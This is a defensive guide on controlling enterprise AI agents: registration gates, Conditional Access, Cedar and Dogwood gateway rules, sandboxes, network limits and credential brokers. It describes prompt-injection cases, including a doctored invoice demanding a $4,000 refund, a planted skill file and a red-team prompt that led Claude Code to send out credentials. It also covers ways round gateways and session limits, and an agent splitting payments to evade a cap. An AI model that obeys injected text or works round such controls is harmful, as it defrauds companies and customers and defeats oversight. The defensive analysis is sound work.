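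Policies that list agents individually become unmanageable as the fleet grows. Companies can instead label each agent with attributes, such as an approval status of "New", "In_Review" or "HR_Approved", and write policies that use the labels. A policy could then let only "HR_Approved" agents open personnel systems. Anyone who can edit the labels can in effect approve agents, so permission to edit them needs as much protection as the policy.

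Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of what happens when a company has no such policy. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* states that Entra blocks an agent's access to any resource that the policy does not explicitly include. Microsoft's security recommendations state that Entra allows every token request from an agent unless a policy blocks unapproved agents. The second account fits the setup instructions better, since a company would hardly need a blocking policy if Entra already blocked everything. A company should test this with an unapproved agent before relying on either account.

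Even a correct policy covers only some of the ways an agent can get access.

| How the agent gets access | Whom the token names as its subject | Which policies apply |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user | Policies for users |
| Under its own identity | The agent | Policies for agent identities |
| Through a user account made for the agent | That account | Policies for agents' user accounts |
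| With an API key | Nobody, as Entra issues no token | None |

A policy that blocks all unapproved agent identities therefore does not block an unapproved agent that acts on behalf of Dana. The retailer has to cover that case with a policy on users, such as one that controls which agent applications they can sign in to. API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs, are a bigger gap because they bypass Entra, so the retailer's policy has no effect if the payment service accepts a key.

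The policies are also less flexible for agents than for people. When a sign-in by Dana looks suspicious, Entra can ask her to confirm it on her phone. An agent working under its own identity has nobody to answer the prompt, so Entra can only block it.

#### Locally installed agents

Agents on employees' own machines are the hardest to control. Microsoft's first measures, in May, covered OpenClaw, which people install on their own devices. Administrators in an early-access programme could see which devices it ran on and use Intune, Microsoft's device management product, to block common ways of running it.

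Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes a more general method, which was in public preview in November. The administrator finds the identifier of an unwanted application and adds it to a list of restricted software. Intune then marks any device with that application as noncompliant, and Conditional Access blocks the device from protected company resources. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, points out that companies already use the same process to enforce operating system versions and disk encryption; only the check for installed agents is new.

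The method has large gaps. It detects installed applications rather than agents, and one agent may run inside several applications. Administrators cannot yet select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from the npm code registry, although coding agents often come in these forms. The block also applies to the whole device, even while the agent is idle, so an employee who has installed a forbidden agent loses access to other company systems. The agent can still run and read whatever is already on the laptop.

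Microsoft has announced controls that restrict a risky local agent without affecting the employee's own access. These would suit most companies better, if they can identify the agent reliably.

#### What is available and what is in preview

Preview features can change, so companies should be careful about building a mandatory gate on them. The table shows the latest status Microsoft had given each feature by late November 2026.

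| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent 365 for agents that act for users or work in the background | Generally available since May |
| Agent 365 for agents that take part in team workflows | Public preview at the May launch |
| Entra Agent ID | Generally available |
| Conditional Access for agent identities | General availability scheduled from July |
| Conditional Access for agents' user accounts | Preview |
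| Entra identities for agents on outside platforms | Preview, with rollout due to finish in December |
| Network discovery of unmanaged agents | Preview in June |
| Blocking devices that have restricted agent applications | Public preview |
| Temporary privileges for agents | Preview |

Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) gives the July date, and Microsoft's setup instructions label agents' user accounts as a preview. Microsoft (2026) announced the temporary privileges in November. A retailer could therefore use finished features to build a gate for its refund agent if the agent works under its own Entra identity, but it could not yet do the same for every agent on its developers' laptops. The policies require an Agent 365 licence, which cost $15 per user per month at launch.

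### How access enforces registration

Under the Agent Baseline, unregistered agents get no credentials or approved connections, so a team that wants its agent to issue refunds has a practical reason to register it, even if security staff aren't checking. Registration is therefore worthwhile when a company doesn't find every unregistered agent.

The same idea partly explains an apparent contradiction in the draft, which blocks the deployment of every unregistered agent but allows unregistered agents below a risk threshold. Both rules can hold if "deployment" means release on a platform that the company controls, while small experiments run elsewhere without company access. The draft doesn't make this distinction explicit, so a company that adopts the draft should define "deployment".

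For example, the retailer could require registration for any agent that touches customer data, moves money or sends messages outside the company. An employee's agent that summarises public news articles would not need to be registered. Familusi and colleagues argue that the threshold is self-enforcing, because an unregistered agent also stays away from anything valuable.

That argument fails when an agent borrows someone's access. For example, a coding agent on a developer's laptop can use the developer's cloud login and the keys stored on the machine, even though the company has granted the agent no access. Registration becomes a condition of access only when valuable systems reject borrowed credentials and agents have to request their own short-lived ones.

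The threshold's second weakness is that the company can't tell whether an unregistered agent is below it without knowing what the agent can do, which can change in an afternoon. The news agent would cross the threshold as soon as its owner connected it to the customer database. Defining the threshold by access is therefore safer than defining it by the employee's intended purpose, because software can check access at the moment of connection. The software would block the connection to the database until someone registered the agent.

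### Where the gate breaks

Admission checks usually run when someone installs or releases software, but a skill may need neither installation nor release. In many agent products, an employee can copy a text file into the right folder and the agent will start to follow it. Familusi and colleagues point out that this involves no installation event, so the usual gate never runs. A skill that exempts customers with a certain code from the refund agent's order lookup could skip all six steps in the table.

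The remedy is to check each component when the agent loads it. At approval, the company records the component's source, permissions, network addresses and intended role, along with its version or a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. When the agent tries to load a component, software outside the agent computes the hash again and blocks the file if it doesn't match an approved one. This works only if the person who copied the file can't also switch off the check, which is hard to guarantee on a laptop that developers fully control.

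Remote components are harder to verify. The retailer can compute the hash of a file on its own server, but it can't inspect the code of a tool that another company operates. It can compare the tool's published description with the one it approved, but the operator could change what the tool does without changing the description. A hosted model poses the same problem if its provider updates it without changing the version number, and the retailer's test results may then no longer apply. Where a provider offers no fixed version, Familusi and colleagues recommend finding another reliable way to detect changes and limiting what the component can access.

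Blocking every change delays many harmless updates and some that fix security flaws. The retailer can keep using the approved version of a file it controls while someone reviews the new one. A remote service may not offer its old version, so a strict gate would halt refunds until the review is finished. That is probably acceptable for a payment tool, but it would be excessive for a tool that looks up postcodes.

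When a component turns out to be malicious, deleting it from one agent isn't enough, because other agents may use it and anyone can copy the file back. The component list shows which agents are affected, and the check at loading can block it everywhere.

A disabled agent can also be re-enabled without passing the gate again. In Entra, a disabled agent identity can't obtain new tokens, but its permissions and group memberships remain in the directory. Microsoft warns that if an administrator re-enables it by mistake, or an attacker does so deliberately, it regains every permission without a new approval. Sponsors can't re-enable agents they have disabled, so an owner or administrator has to do it. A company that wants a stricter gate can remove an agent's permissions when disabling it and treat re-enabling it as a new release.

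## Checking every tool call against policy

Registration determines whether the refund agent may run. Once it is running, a gateway, which is a service between agents and their tools, allows or denies each call passing through it, such as a request to refund $180 on a particular order.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an agent platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an unusually well-documented gateway, which gets its rules from a feature called Policy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced Policy's full release in March and explained that security and operations teams can set the rules without changing any agent's code. AWS's documents describe how the product should work but don't report how many harmful calls it has stopped.

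### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer complains about a broken lamp, and the model responds with a tool call to refund $180 on her order. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a design in which the call would go through five steps.

1. The harness sends the call to the gateway. The payment service has not received anything yet.
2. The gateway identifies the principal (who is asking), the action (which tool they want to use) and the resource (what the request is directed at, which in AgentCore is the gateway itself). The principal comes from the signed access token sent with the call. The order number and the amount are extra context.
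3. A policy engine, which stores the company's rules, compares the request with them.
4. The gateway forwards the call to the payment service or refuses it.
5. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, records the decision.

Besides allowing or denying a call, some systems can hold it until a person approves it. In *AgentSpec* (2025), an earlier rule language for agents, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent attempts a payment above a set amount, the user must confirm it. AgentCore's rules can only allow or deny a call, so a company has to build the hold from other components.

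An investigator reading the log also needs to know which rules applied to each decision. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that stores a hash of the whole rule set with each decision, so that anyone can rerun an old request against the old rules and get the same result. Each log entry also contains a hash computed from the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the entire chain, so the company has to keep a recent hash somewhere else or sign the entries.

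The retailer could put the same checks in the code of each tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* accepts that such checks are sturdier than instructions in a prompt, but argues that a company can't easily audit security rules scattered across many tools. This argument is weak for a retailer with one payment service, but much stronger for one with hundreds of tools and many teams.

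### Permits and forbids

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Each rule either permits or forbids requests. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule and no forbid rule matches it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and an empty rule set denies every request.

A short policy for the refund agent could consist of one rule from the support team and one from the central security team:

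```
// Support team
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("agent") &&
  principal.getTag("agent") == "refund-agent"
};

// Central security team
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has refundAmount &&
  context.input.refundAmount <= 200
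};
```

The permit rule lets the refund agent issue refunds and sets no limit on the amount. The forbid rule applies to everyone and blocks any refund unless its stated amount is $200 or less. Three calls show how the rules combine.

| Call | Does the permit match? | Does the forbid match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $180 for the broken lamp | Yes | No | Allow |
| Refund $4,000, as hidden text in an invoice demands | Yes | Yes | Deny |
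| Change a customer's bank details | No | No | Deny |

The gateway denies the third call even though nobody wrote a rule about bank details. Because the forbid uses "unless", it fails closed and also blocks a call with no amount, which some payment tools might treat as a request to refund the whole order. A rule that blocked amounts above $200 would not match that call.

A limit binds other teams only if it is written as a forbid rule. AWS gives an example with a permit rule for refunds under $500 and a forbid rule for orders more than 90 days old. It concludes that the gateway will always deny a refund over $500, which is true as long as there are no other rules. If another team added a permit with no limit, a $4,000 refund on a recent order would go through, because it would match that permit and no forbid.

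A team that can write only permits cannot override the central forbid. A new permit may add a match in the middle column of the table, but it never removes a matching forbid from the next column. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues prove that their own system has the equivalent property, which they call "deny dominance". Once a prohibition matches, adding permissive rules cannot loosen the decision.

All of this depends on who may edit the policy store. A team that can delete the forbid, detach the policy engine from the gateway or switch it to a mode that only logs decisions can waive the limit. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows that the same command, create-policy, adds both permits and forbids to the store, so anyone who can use it to add permits can also add forbids. The retailer could have teams submit their rules to a shared repository, where software rejects anything except a permit,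 and let only the central release process change the store. It also has to protect the system that issues tokens, since the permit relies on the token's "agent" tag.

A team with the right to add forbids can't loosen anything, but a careless forbid from one team could stop every other team's agents.

### What a rule can know about a call

The refund policy takes the agent's name from the token and the amount from the model's own tool call. AWS points out that the model cannot invent or alter what the token contains. The model does supply the amount, but a rule can still rely on it because the payment service pays exactly the amount in the call, so an attacker gains nothing by making the agent understate it.

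AWS's 90-day rule can be bypassed because it takes the order date from the tool call. If a doctored invoice leads the model to enter a recent date for an old order, the call will still pass the rule. The rule works only if the payment service checks the date against its own records. The same applies to any input that describes the world instead of determining what the call does, such as a "reason" field or a statement that the customer has returned the goods.

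A rule about a tool also controls little of what the tool does internally. A post on AWS's open-source blog introducing TOLAP, a project for finer access control, describes an agent with permission to call a tool that searches a clinical database. The gateway has logged the call, but that permission doesn't determine which patients' records the agent may see. The retailer's order lookup has the same problem if it accepts free-form searches. But if it takes the customer's number as a separate input, the gateway can compare that number with the one in the token.

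AWS has done something similar for its agents' stored memories. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026), a company can put a gateway in front of the memory store. The gateway turns 12 memory operations into Cedar actions, so a rule can restrict each user to their own data.

### Finding mistakes in the rules

Staff can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Software then checks that the rule refers to real tools and inputs, converts it into a mathematical formula, and looks for logical errors. One of AWS's examples permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. This rule can never permit a refund because it uses "and" instead of "or". Another permits a discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order.

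The software can also compare an old rule set with a new one. In AWS's example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products until someone adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, because the extra condition narrows the exclusion even though it looks stricter. The comparison shows that the new rules are more permissive. This helps a reviewer who must approve changes to a central forbid rule without working through every case.

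The analysis can't detect a rule that is logically sound but wrong. If someone types a limit of 2,000 instead of 200, the software will accept it. Comparing the rules with the previous version would show that they have become looser, but somebody still has to notice that this wasn't intended.

### Harm spread over several calls

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it returns the same decision for the hundredth $199 refund as for the first. The gateway permits exporting the transaction list and sending an email as separate steps, and Cedar doesn't distinguish an email the agent sends just after the export from an ordinary one.

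Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a formal model for rules about sequences, under the subtitle "Policies on Paths". A path is the list of steps an agent has taken so far in a task, with the inputs and outputs of each. Before the next step, every policy computes a number from four things:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = a probability between 0 and 1

The policy function takes four inputs: the agent and its registered details (A), the path so far (P), the step the agent proposes (s), and information shared across all the company's agents (Σ). It returns the probability that taking the step would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same probability.

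Ordinary access control is a special case of the model. It depends only on A and the type of step, and returns 0 for a permitted tool and 1 for any other. Prompt instructions don't fit the model because they make some paths less likely but don't evaluate any step.

The rule against data leaks considers what the agent has already read as well as the action it proposes. Each data source gets a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy returns the highest level the agent has touched during the task, divided by the top of the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 5, with public postcodes at 0 and the customer list at 4, the same email scores 0 when the agent has read only the postcodes and 0.8 when it has read the customer list.

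The shared information, Σ, is for detecting violations that don't show up in any single agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advising agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent acts within its own permissions, so the violation is visible only in a record that covers both.

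A policy engine then combines the separate results into one score, v, for the proposed step:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If the leak rule returns 0.8 and another rule returns 0.5, v is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. The company sets a limit on expected violations and tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents within that limit, because an engine judged only on violations would do best by blocking everything.

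Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the step violates at least one policy, but that is true only if violations of different policies are independent. If two policies measure the same risk, v counts it twice. Adding policies also raises v. If a hundred policies each return 1%, v is 63%. It's unclear where the probabilities would come from. The paper lists their calibration as an open problem and reports no experiments.

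These objections matter less in practice, because Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to be yes-or-no rules, such as whether an approval has taken place. If every policy returns 0 or 1, v is 1 whenever any policy returns 1, which works like a Cedar forbid. The engine also doesn't have to reread a long path at every step, because most rules need only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and the number of steps.

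#### Temporal policies in AgentCore

In August 2026, AWS added temporal policies, which are rules that take account of earlier calls (*Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*). They are written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, so existing Cedar rules remain valid. In the formal model, they add P, the path, but not Σ, because each rule can use the history of only one session.

A Dogwood rule to stop the refund agent from emailing an exported transaction list could look like this:

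```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SendEmail",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"ExportTransactions"::request{
      eventResource: resource }
};
```

After an authorised export, the gateway denies every email from that session for 24 hours, even a harmless reply to a customer. The rule can also miss a leak. If the agent saves the exported list in its long-term memory, a later session starts with an empty history and can email it.

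Other patterns in AWS's documentation would suit the retailer:

- The agent may refund only an order that it has looked up within the past hour. This ties a value supplied by the model to one that a tool returned.
- The gateway denies further refunds once the session's total reaches a set amount. In AWS's example the threshold is $3,000, so after two transfers of $1,000 it denies a third.
- The agent may not repeat a refund within a minute of the last one.

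Temporal rules can also require approval before a call is allowed. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a sale of shares only if a sale of the same number of shares in the same stock was approved within the past hour. The retailer could limit the original permit to refunds of up to $100 and add a second permit, for refunds of up to $200, that requires an approval for the same order and amount. The gateway would then deny a $180 refund that had no approval. The agent would call an approval tool, which asks a member of staff, and retry the refund if they approve it. The tool must get its answer from a person, because otherwise the agent could approve its own request. Another condition can limit each approval to one refund. A rule can also require two approvals, but AWS warns that the count doesn't show whether they came from two different people.

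Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six outcomes besides allow and deny: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it, and roll it back. Some of these would need care. If a gateway modified a $350 refund to fit the $200 limit, the customer would get the wrong amount and the agent might not detect the change.

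#### Where temporal rules fail

A spending limit can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The two rules differ by one word, and both work correctly when the calls arrive one at a time.

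Counting by session is a bigger weakness. The caller supplies the session identifier, so a caller can reset every count by starting a new session. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The limit can also fail without an attacker. If each of the retailer's customer conversations is its own session, a rule that allows 50 refunds per session doesn't cap the day's total.

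AWS also added rate limiting to the gateway on August 6, according to *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* (Kamino, 2026). AWS describes it as a ceiling on costs that holds however the agent behaves. The payment service is still the best place for the cap of 50 refunds a day, because it handles every refund regardless of session or gateway.

Temporal policies also have practical drawbacks. Each policy engine can hold only 25 of them, and none can cover events more than 24 hours old. When someone adds or changes one, AWS ends the sessions in progress, so a central team's updates interrupt agents in the middle of their work. AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's mathematical analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions. The retailer would therefore do well to keep simple limits in plain Cedar, where software can analyse them, and use temporal rules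 only for sequences.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

Even a rule that uses the full history can't detect every violation. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from sharing too much with an approved one. Medical details that are appropriate in a health application violate privacy when sent to a restaurant booking service. Whether a detail is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and why it is sent.

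Tran and colleagues propose using both kinds of check. Each agent gets a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside it and intercepts its tool calls, its messages to other agents and its outside connections. The sidecar checks clear-cut requests against fixed rules and sends those that depend on context to a model. It can allow a request, deny it, remove sensitive parts or ask a person. A central service that the agents can't reach writes the rules and distributes them to the sidecars. Tran and colleagues don't report tests of this design.

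AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) explains that the AgentCore gateway can scan the inputs and outputs of tool calls for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information, and use the results in its rules. A rule might deny any call whose prompt injection score is above a threshold. The gateway enforces this fixed threshold, but an attack that scores low still gets through. Such a rule is therefore best used to deny calls that other rules would allow, and never to permit calls they would block.

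#### GovernBench

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues have measured how fixed rules perform on a large set of test cases. Their system, VeriWeave Govern, allows an action, sends it to a person for review, or denies it. When these results conflict, the strictest applies. Actions that match no rule go to review. Some rules also require specific evidence, such as a current, signed change approval before an agent releases software, and other documents can't replace it.

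The team built a benchmark, GovernBench, with 60,000 artificial cases, 2,000 from each of 30 random seeds. The cases cover five areas, including healthcare, finance and public administration. Some contain attacks, such as forged signatures, outdated documents, or a harmful action under an unfamiliar tool name. A program assigned the correct answer to each case.

VeriWeave's accuracy was 0.9888. It gave about 670 wrong answers, but none of them allowed an action that should have been denied or sent to review. Ordinary role-based access control had an accuracy of 0.5864 and wrongly allowed many actions. The comparison favors VeriWeave because role-based rules don't account for evidence or review, and the correct answers depend on both. The program that assigned the correct answers follows the same principles as VeriWeave, so the score mainly shows that the software works as designed.

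More informative are the tests in which the team removed one part of the system at a time.

| Part removed | Share of all cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| Evidence requirements | 28.7% |
| Priority of denials over other results | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% |
| Human review | 8.9% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.1% |

The figure for denials supports Cedar's rule that a forbid overrides every permit. The exact percentages depend on how many cases of each kind the team generated, and a real company's mix would differ.

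The team also wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and had two people label them independently. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a language model, agreed with the human labels in 97.3% of cases, while the rule-based systems VeriWeave, Cedar and Open Policy Agent (another widely used policy engine) each agreed in 80%. None of the four wrongly allowed anything. Each rule-based system made 30 errors, all of which involved sending an action to review that both people would have allowed. Those errors affected more than a third of the 80 actions that the people would have allowed.

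The three rule-based systems scored identically because their policies were equivalent. The developers' first labels also differed from the annotators' on 30 cases, again because the developers chose review where the annotators chose allow. The needless reviews probably came from overcautious policies rather than from the use of fixed rules, so better policies could remove some of them.

Gemma's impressive result doesn't justify giving a model the final decision on refunds. Only 70 of the 150 cases called for review or denial, and a model that wrongly allowed 4% of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of wrongly allowing none of the 70. The team did not run Gemma on GovernBench's attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles attempts to deceive it. The two annotators agreed on every case, which suggests that the scenarios were clearer than many real requests. Gemma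 was also slower, averaging 1.34 seconds per decision compared with about 9 milliseconds for Cedar, though they ran in different set-ups.

The retailer could use a model for decisions where a mistake would cost little. The fixed limit would block every refund above $200, and the model would decide which of the remaining doubtful refunds need human review. A deceived model could then let through a wrongful refund of up to $200, but not one of $4,000.

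### What to tell an agent after a denial

When the gateway refuses the $4,000 refund, its reply influences what the agent does next. If the reply reports only a failure, the agent may treat it as a technical fault and keep trying, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. If the reply includes the $200 limit, the agent may split the payment into 20 refunds of $200, which fit within the daily cap of 50. This can happen without an attacker controlling the agent, since splitting the payment is a reasonable way to finish the task as the agent interprets it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated.

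A useful reply states that policy forbids the call, that retrying won't help, and what the agent may do instead, such as passing the case to staff. The rule's name and exact threshold can go in the log instead. Hiding the threshold from the agent is only a minor precaution, because an attacker can find it by trying different amounts. To prevent split payments, the payment service should refuse to refund more on an order than the customer paid.

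VeriWeave returns the reasons for each decision and can also compute which changes to a request would alter the result. Staff can use this information to understand a refusal or test new rules. A manipulated agent could use it to get around the rules, so it should go to people and not into the text the model reads.

When an agent requests the list of available tools, AgentCore leaves out any that the rules would deny regardless of the inputs. The refund agent would not see the tool for changing bank details, but it would see the refund tool, because the rules allow some refunds. If a manipulated agent guesses the name of a hidden tool and calls it, the gateway still denies the call.

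Repeated denials can also be a warning sign. AgentCore records each one in the session's history, and a temporal rule can block a sensitive action after a denial. However, the history stores denied calls and tool failures as the same type of event, so a rule that reacts to any event of that type could lock out the refund agent just because the payment service was briefly offline.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

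AWS says its policies apply to tool traffic routed through the gateway. If the refund agent can connect to the payment service by another route, none of the rules apply to that connection, and the gateway's log won't show it.

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent consults the policy engine but could skip it, from enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the engine. Many set-ups that look enforced are partly voluntary. A builder may configure the agent to use the gateway but leave an old payment key on the same server. An agent that can write and run code can also make its own connections, for instance by writing a program that sends email without the approved email tool.

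Tran and colleagues point to Ethane, an earlier design for company networks. Its central argument was that network policies work only if all traffic passes through the point where they are enforced. A sidecar, like a gateway, can't enforce policy on connections that the agent opens around it.

Even between AWS's own services, temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and agents hosted in a different AWS account or region. If a request passes through a component the company runs itself, that component has to forward a special token, or the rules no longer apply after that point. A missing session identifier is less of a danger, because a gateway with temporal rules rejects the request.

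Agents that work mainly with files and shell commands may rarely use a gateway. AWS has since introduced Strands Box, a closed environment for such agents. It uses Dogwood, which applies similar rules closer to where the agents run.

The retailer can make the gateway the refund agent's only route to the payment service. The payment service should reject any credential except the gateway's, and the network should block direct connections from the agent's server. The retailer can test this by logging in to that server and trying to issue a refund without the gateway, using every key and token stored there.

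## Limiting what an agent can reach: isolation, network access and credentials

A gateway protects the payment service only while its rules are correct and every call passes through it. If someone types a limit of 2,000 instead of 200, or the refund agent finds an old payment key on its server, three other controls limit the loss by restricting what the agent can reach. A sandbox separates the agent from the machine it runs on. The network blocks connections to any destination the company hasn't approved. A credential broker supplies short-lived access at the moment of use.

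The refund agent needs access to very little. The retailer's developers also use a coding agent, which is much harder to confine because it installs packages and runs programs it has just written.

### Isolation

In a sandbox, an agent gets only the files and programs its task needs, not everything on the developer's laptop. If the agent follows hidden instructions in a downloaded package to delete everything, it can delete only its own copy of one project.

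Sandboxes also remove most of the confirmation prompts that developers click through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and edit the project folder but has no network access by default, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. The company also built an automatic mode that approves safer actions in place of the user and catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run.

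Anthropic isolates its three main agent products in different ways, with different costs.

| Product | Kind of isolation | What the agent can damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service that can run code | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from one session | The agent can't work on the user's own files |
| Claude Code | Limits enforced by the computer's operating system | The project folder | Users must understand the commands they approve |
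| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work | A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system | Folders the user shares with it | A whole virtual machine has to start first |

The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs later, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

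Starting a fresh environment for every task takes time, so builders may try to avoid it. Familusi and colleagues recommend keeping a pool of environments ready and destroying each one after use, so that nothing carries over to the next task. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes another remedy, which is to run the harness separately from the sandbox so that the model can start work before any container exists.

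Sandboxes can fail in several ways, including through flaws in their software. Anthropic found that such flaws were mostly in the parts it had written itself, while the standard isolation software underneath, which well-funded attackers have tested for years, proved dependable. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. Buyers can seldom judge such weaknesses in advance. Willison (2026) praises Anthropic's account but often complains that sandbox products are rarely documented well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

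An agent's finished work can also cause harm after it leaves the sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents the limits on its coding agent Codex, warns that other tools or people may later run a script outside the sandbox where the agent wrote it. Familusi and colleagues would let generated code run freely inside the sandbox but put it through the same release checks as human work before it leaves.

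Some tools run outside the sandbox. The limits in *Permissions* cover commands on the user's machine, while connectors, MCP servers and browser tools have separate controls. A sandbox around the refund agent's code would therefore not stop a $4,000 request sent through its payment connector.

### Outbound network access

Under a default-deny rule, the refund agent can connect only to its model provider and the gateway. If the model follows an instruction to upload the customer list to an unknown website, the upload fails.

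In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When the researcher repeated the prompt 25 times, the agent complied 24 times. Anthropic's model-level defenses rely on what the user intends, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

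The drawback for builders is that harmless work stops whenever it needs an unapproved destination, which may happen several times a week for a coding agent. Red Hat describes a sandbox called OpenShell that groups blocked connections and turns them into suggested rules with confidence scores. This would save security staff some work, but a person should still approve the suggestions, because an attack also produces blocked connections. Familusi and colleagues consider blocked attempts one of the earliest signs that an agent has read a doctored document, so the retailer should log them even if it doesn't intend to allow the connections.

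Restrictions on agents' network access often aren't switched on. Pluto Security, a security firm, tested Anthropic's hosted service for running agents and found that its network controls worked, but that the default setting gave agents full outbound access. The service also keeps some connections to Anthropic open that aren't on the customer's list of allowed connections. Codex starts with network access off, but turning it on without adding domain rules gives the agent full access.

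Data can also leave through destinations that the company has approved for good reasons. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's own service to function, and an outside researcher showed that data could be sent out through that connection. The filter correctly allowed the traffic because the address was approved. Anthropic now assumes that approving a domain permits every function available there, and it inspects requests to its own service more closely. If the retailer approves a file-sharing site so an agent can collect suppliers' invoices, it has probably also approved uploads to other people's folders on that site.

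### Credentials issued at the moment of use

A credential broker holds the lasting keys to a company's systems and gives agents temporary access to them. For a refund, it could work like this:

1. The refund agent requests a refund on a particular order.
2. The broker confirms which agent is asking and for which task, and checks that policy allows the request.
3. The broker attaches a credential that works only at the payment service and only for a few minutes. The agent never sees it.
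4. The payment service makes the refund, and the credential expires.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends adding the credential only after the policy check succeeds. Hidden instructions can't make the agent reveal a credential that is in neither its files nor the text the model reads.

In its hosted service, Anthropic keeps keys where code in the sandbox can't reach them. Companies could instead give the agent a key with limited permissions and accept that someone might steal it. Anthropic considers this insufficient because it assumes there are things a model can't do with limited access, and models keep getting more capable.

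A broker can also restrict access more tightly than the system behind it does. Anthropic says the web version of Claude Code sends all commands for the version control system Git through a proxy that checks the credential, the repository and the branch (a separate line of changes). An agent can save its work on its own branch but cannot alter other code that the developer's account could change.

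This creates integration work for builders. Some older systems accept only a permanent key, so the company has to put a proxy in front of them that adds the key where the agent can't reach it. An agent with no keys of its own can do nothing when the broker is down. The broker is also an obvious target because it holds the keys to many systems.

A broker can stop issuing credentials immediately, but OpenAI points out that those already issued work until they expire or someone revokes them. An agent can take many actions before even a short-lived credential expires. If a refund takes two seconds, a ten-minute credential that isn't tied to one order allows 300 refunds, or $60,000 at $200 each. The payment service's daily cap would still limit the loss to $10,000. Familusi and colleagues would also bind each credential to its authorised holder, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere.

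A broker also can't stop an agent from misusing access that policy allows, such as by requesting a wrongful refund of $190.

### Capability profiles

No company could choose files, destinations, credentials and running times separately for thousands of agents. A capability profile sets them all for one kind of work. The retailer might define these two:

| Limit | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
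| Files | A temporary folder | One project, without its password files |
| Network | The gateway and the model provider | The company's code host and one package registry |
| Credentials | Refunds and lookups for the current case | One branch of the current repository |
| Running time | Five minutes | Two hours |

Familusi and colleagues propose a scheme in which a central team writes the profiles, keeps every version, and assigns them to teams through an auditable process. An agent can't choose its own profile, because text in a document it reads, such as an invoice, could then lead it to choose a broader one.

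Codex offers something close to this, though the feature was still in beta in July 2026. Administrators list the profiles that employees may select, and Codex denies every other profile, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions. One built-in profile, which has the word "danger" in its name, removes all of the local sandbox's restrictions.

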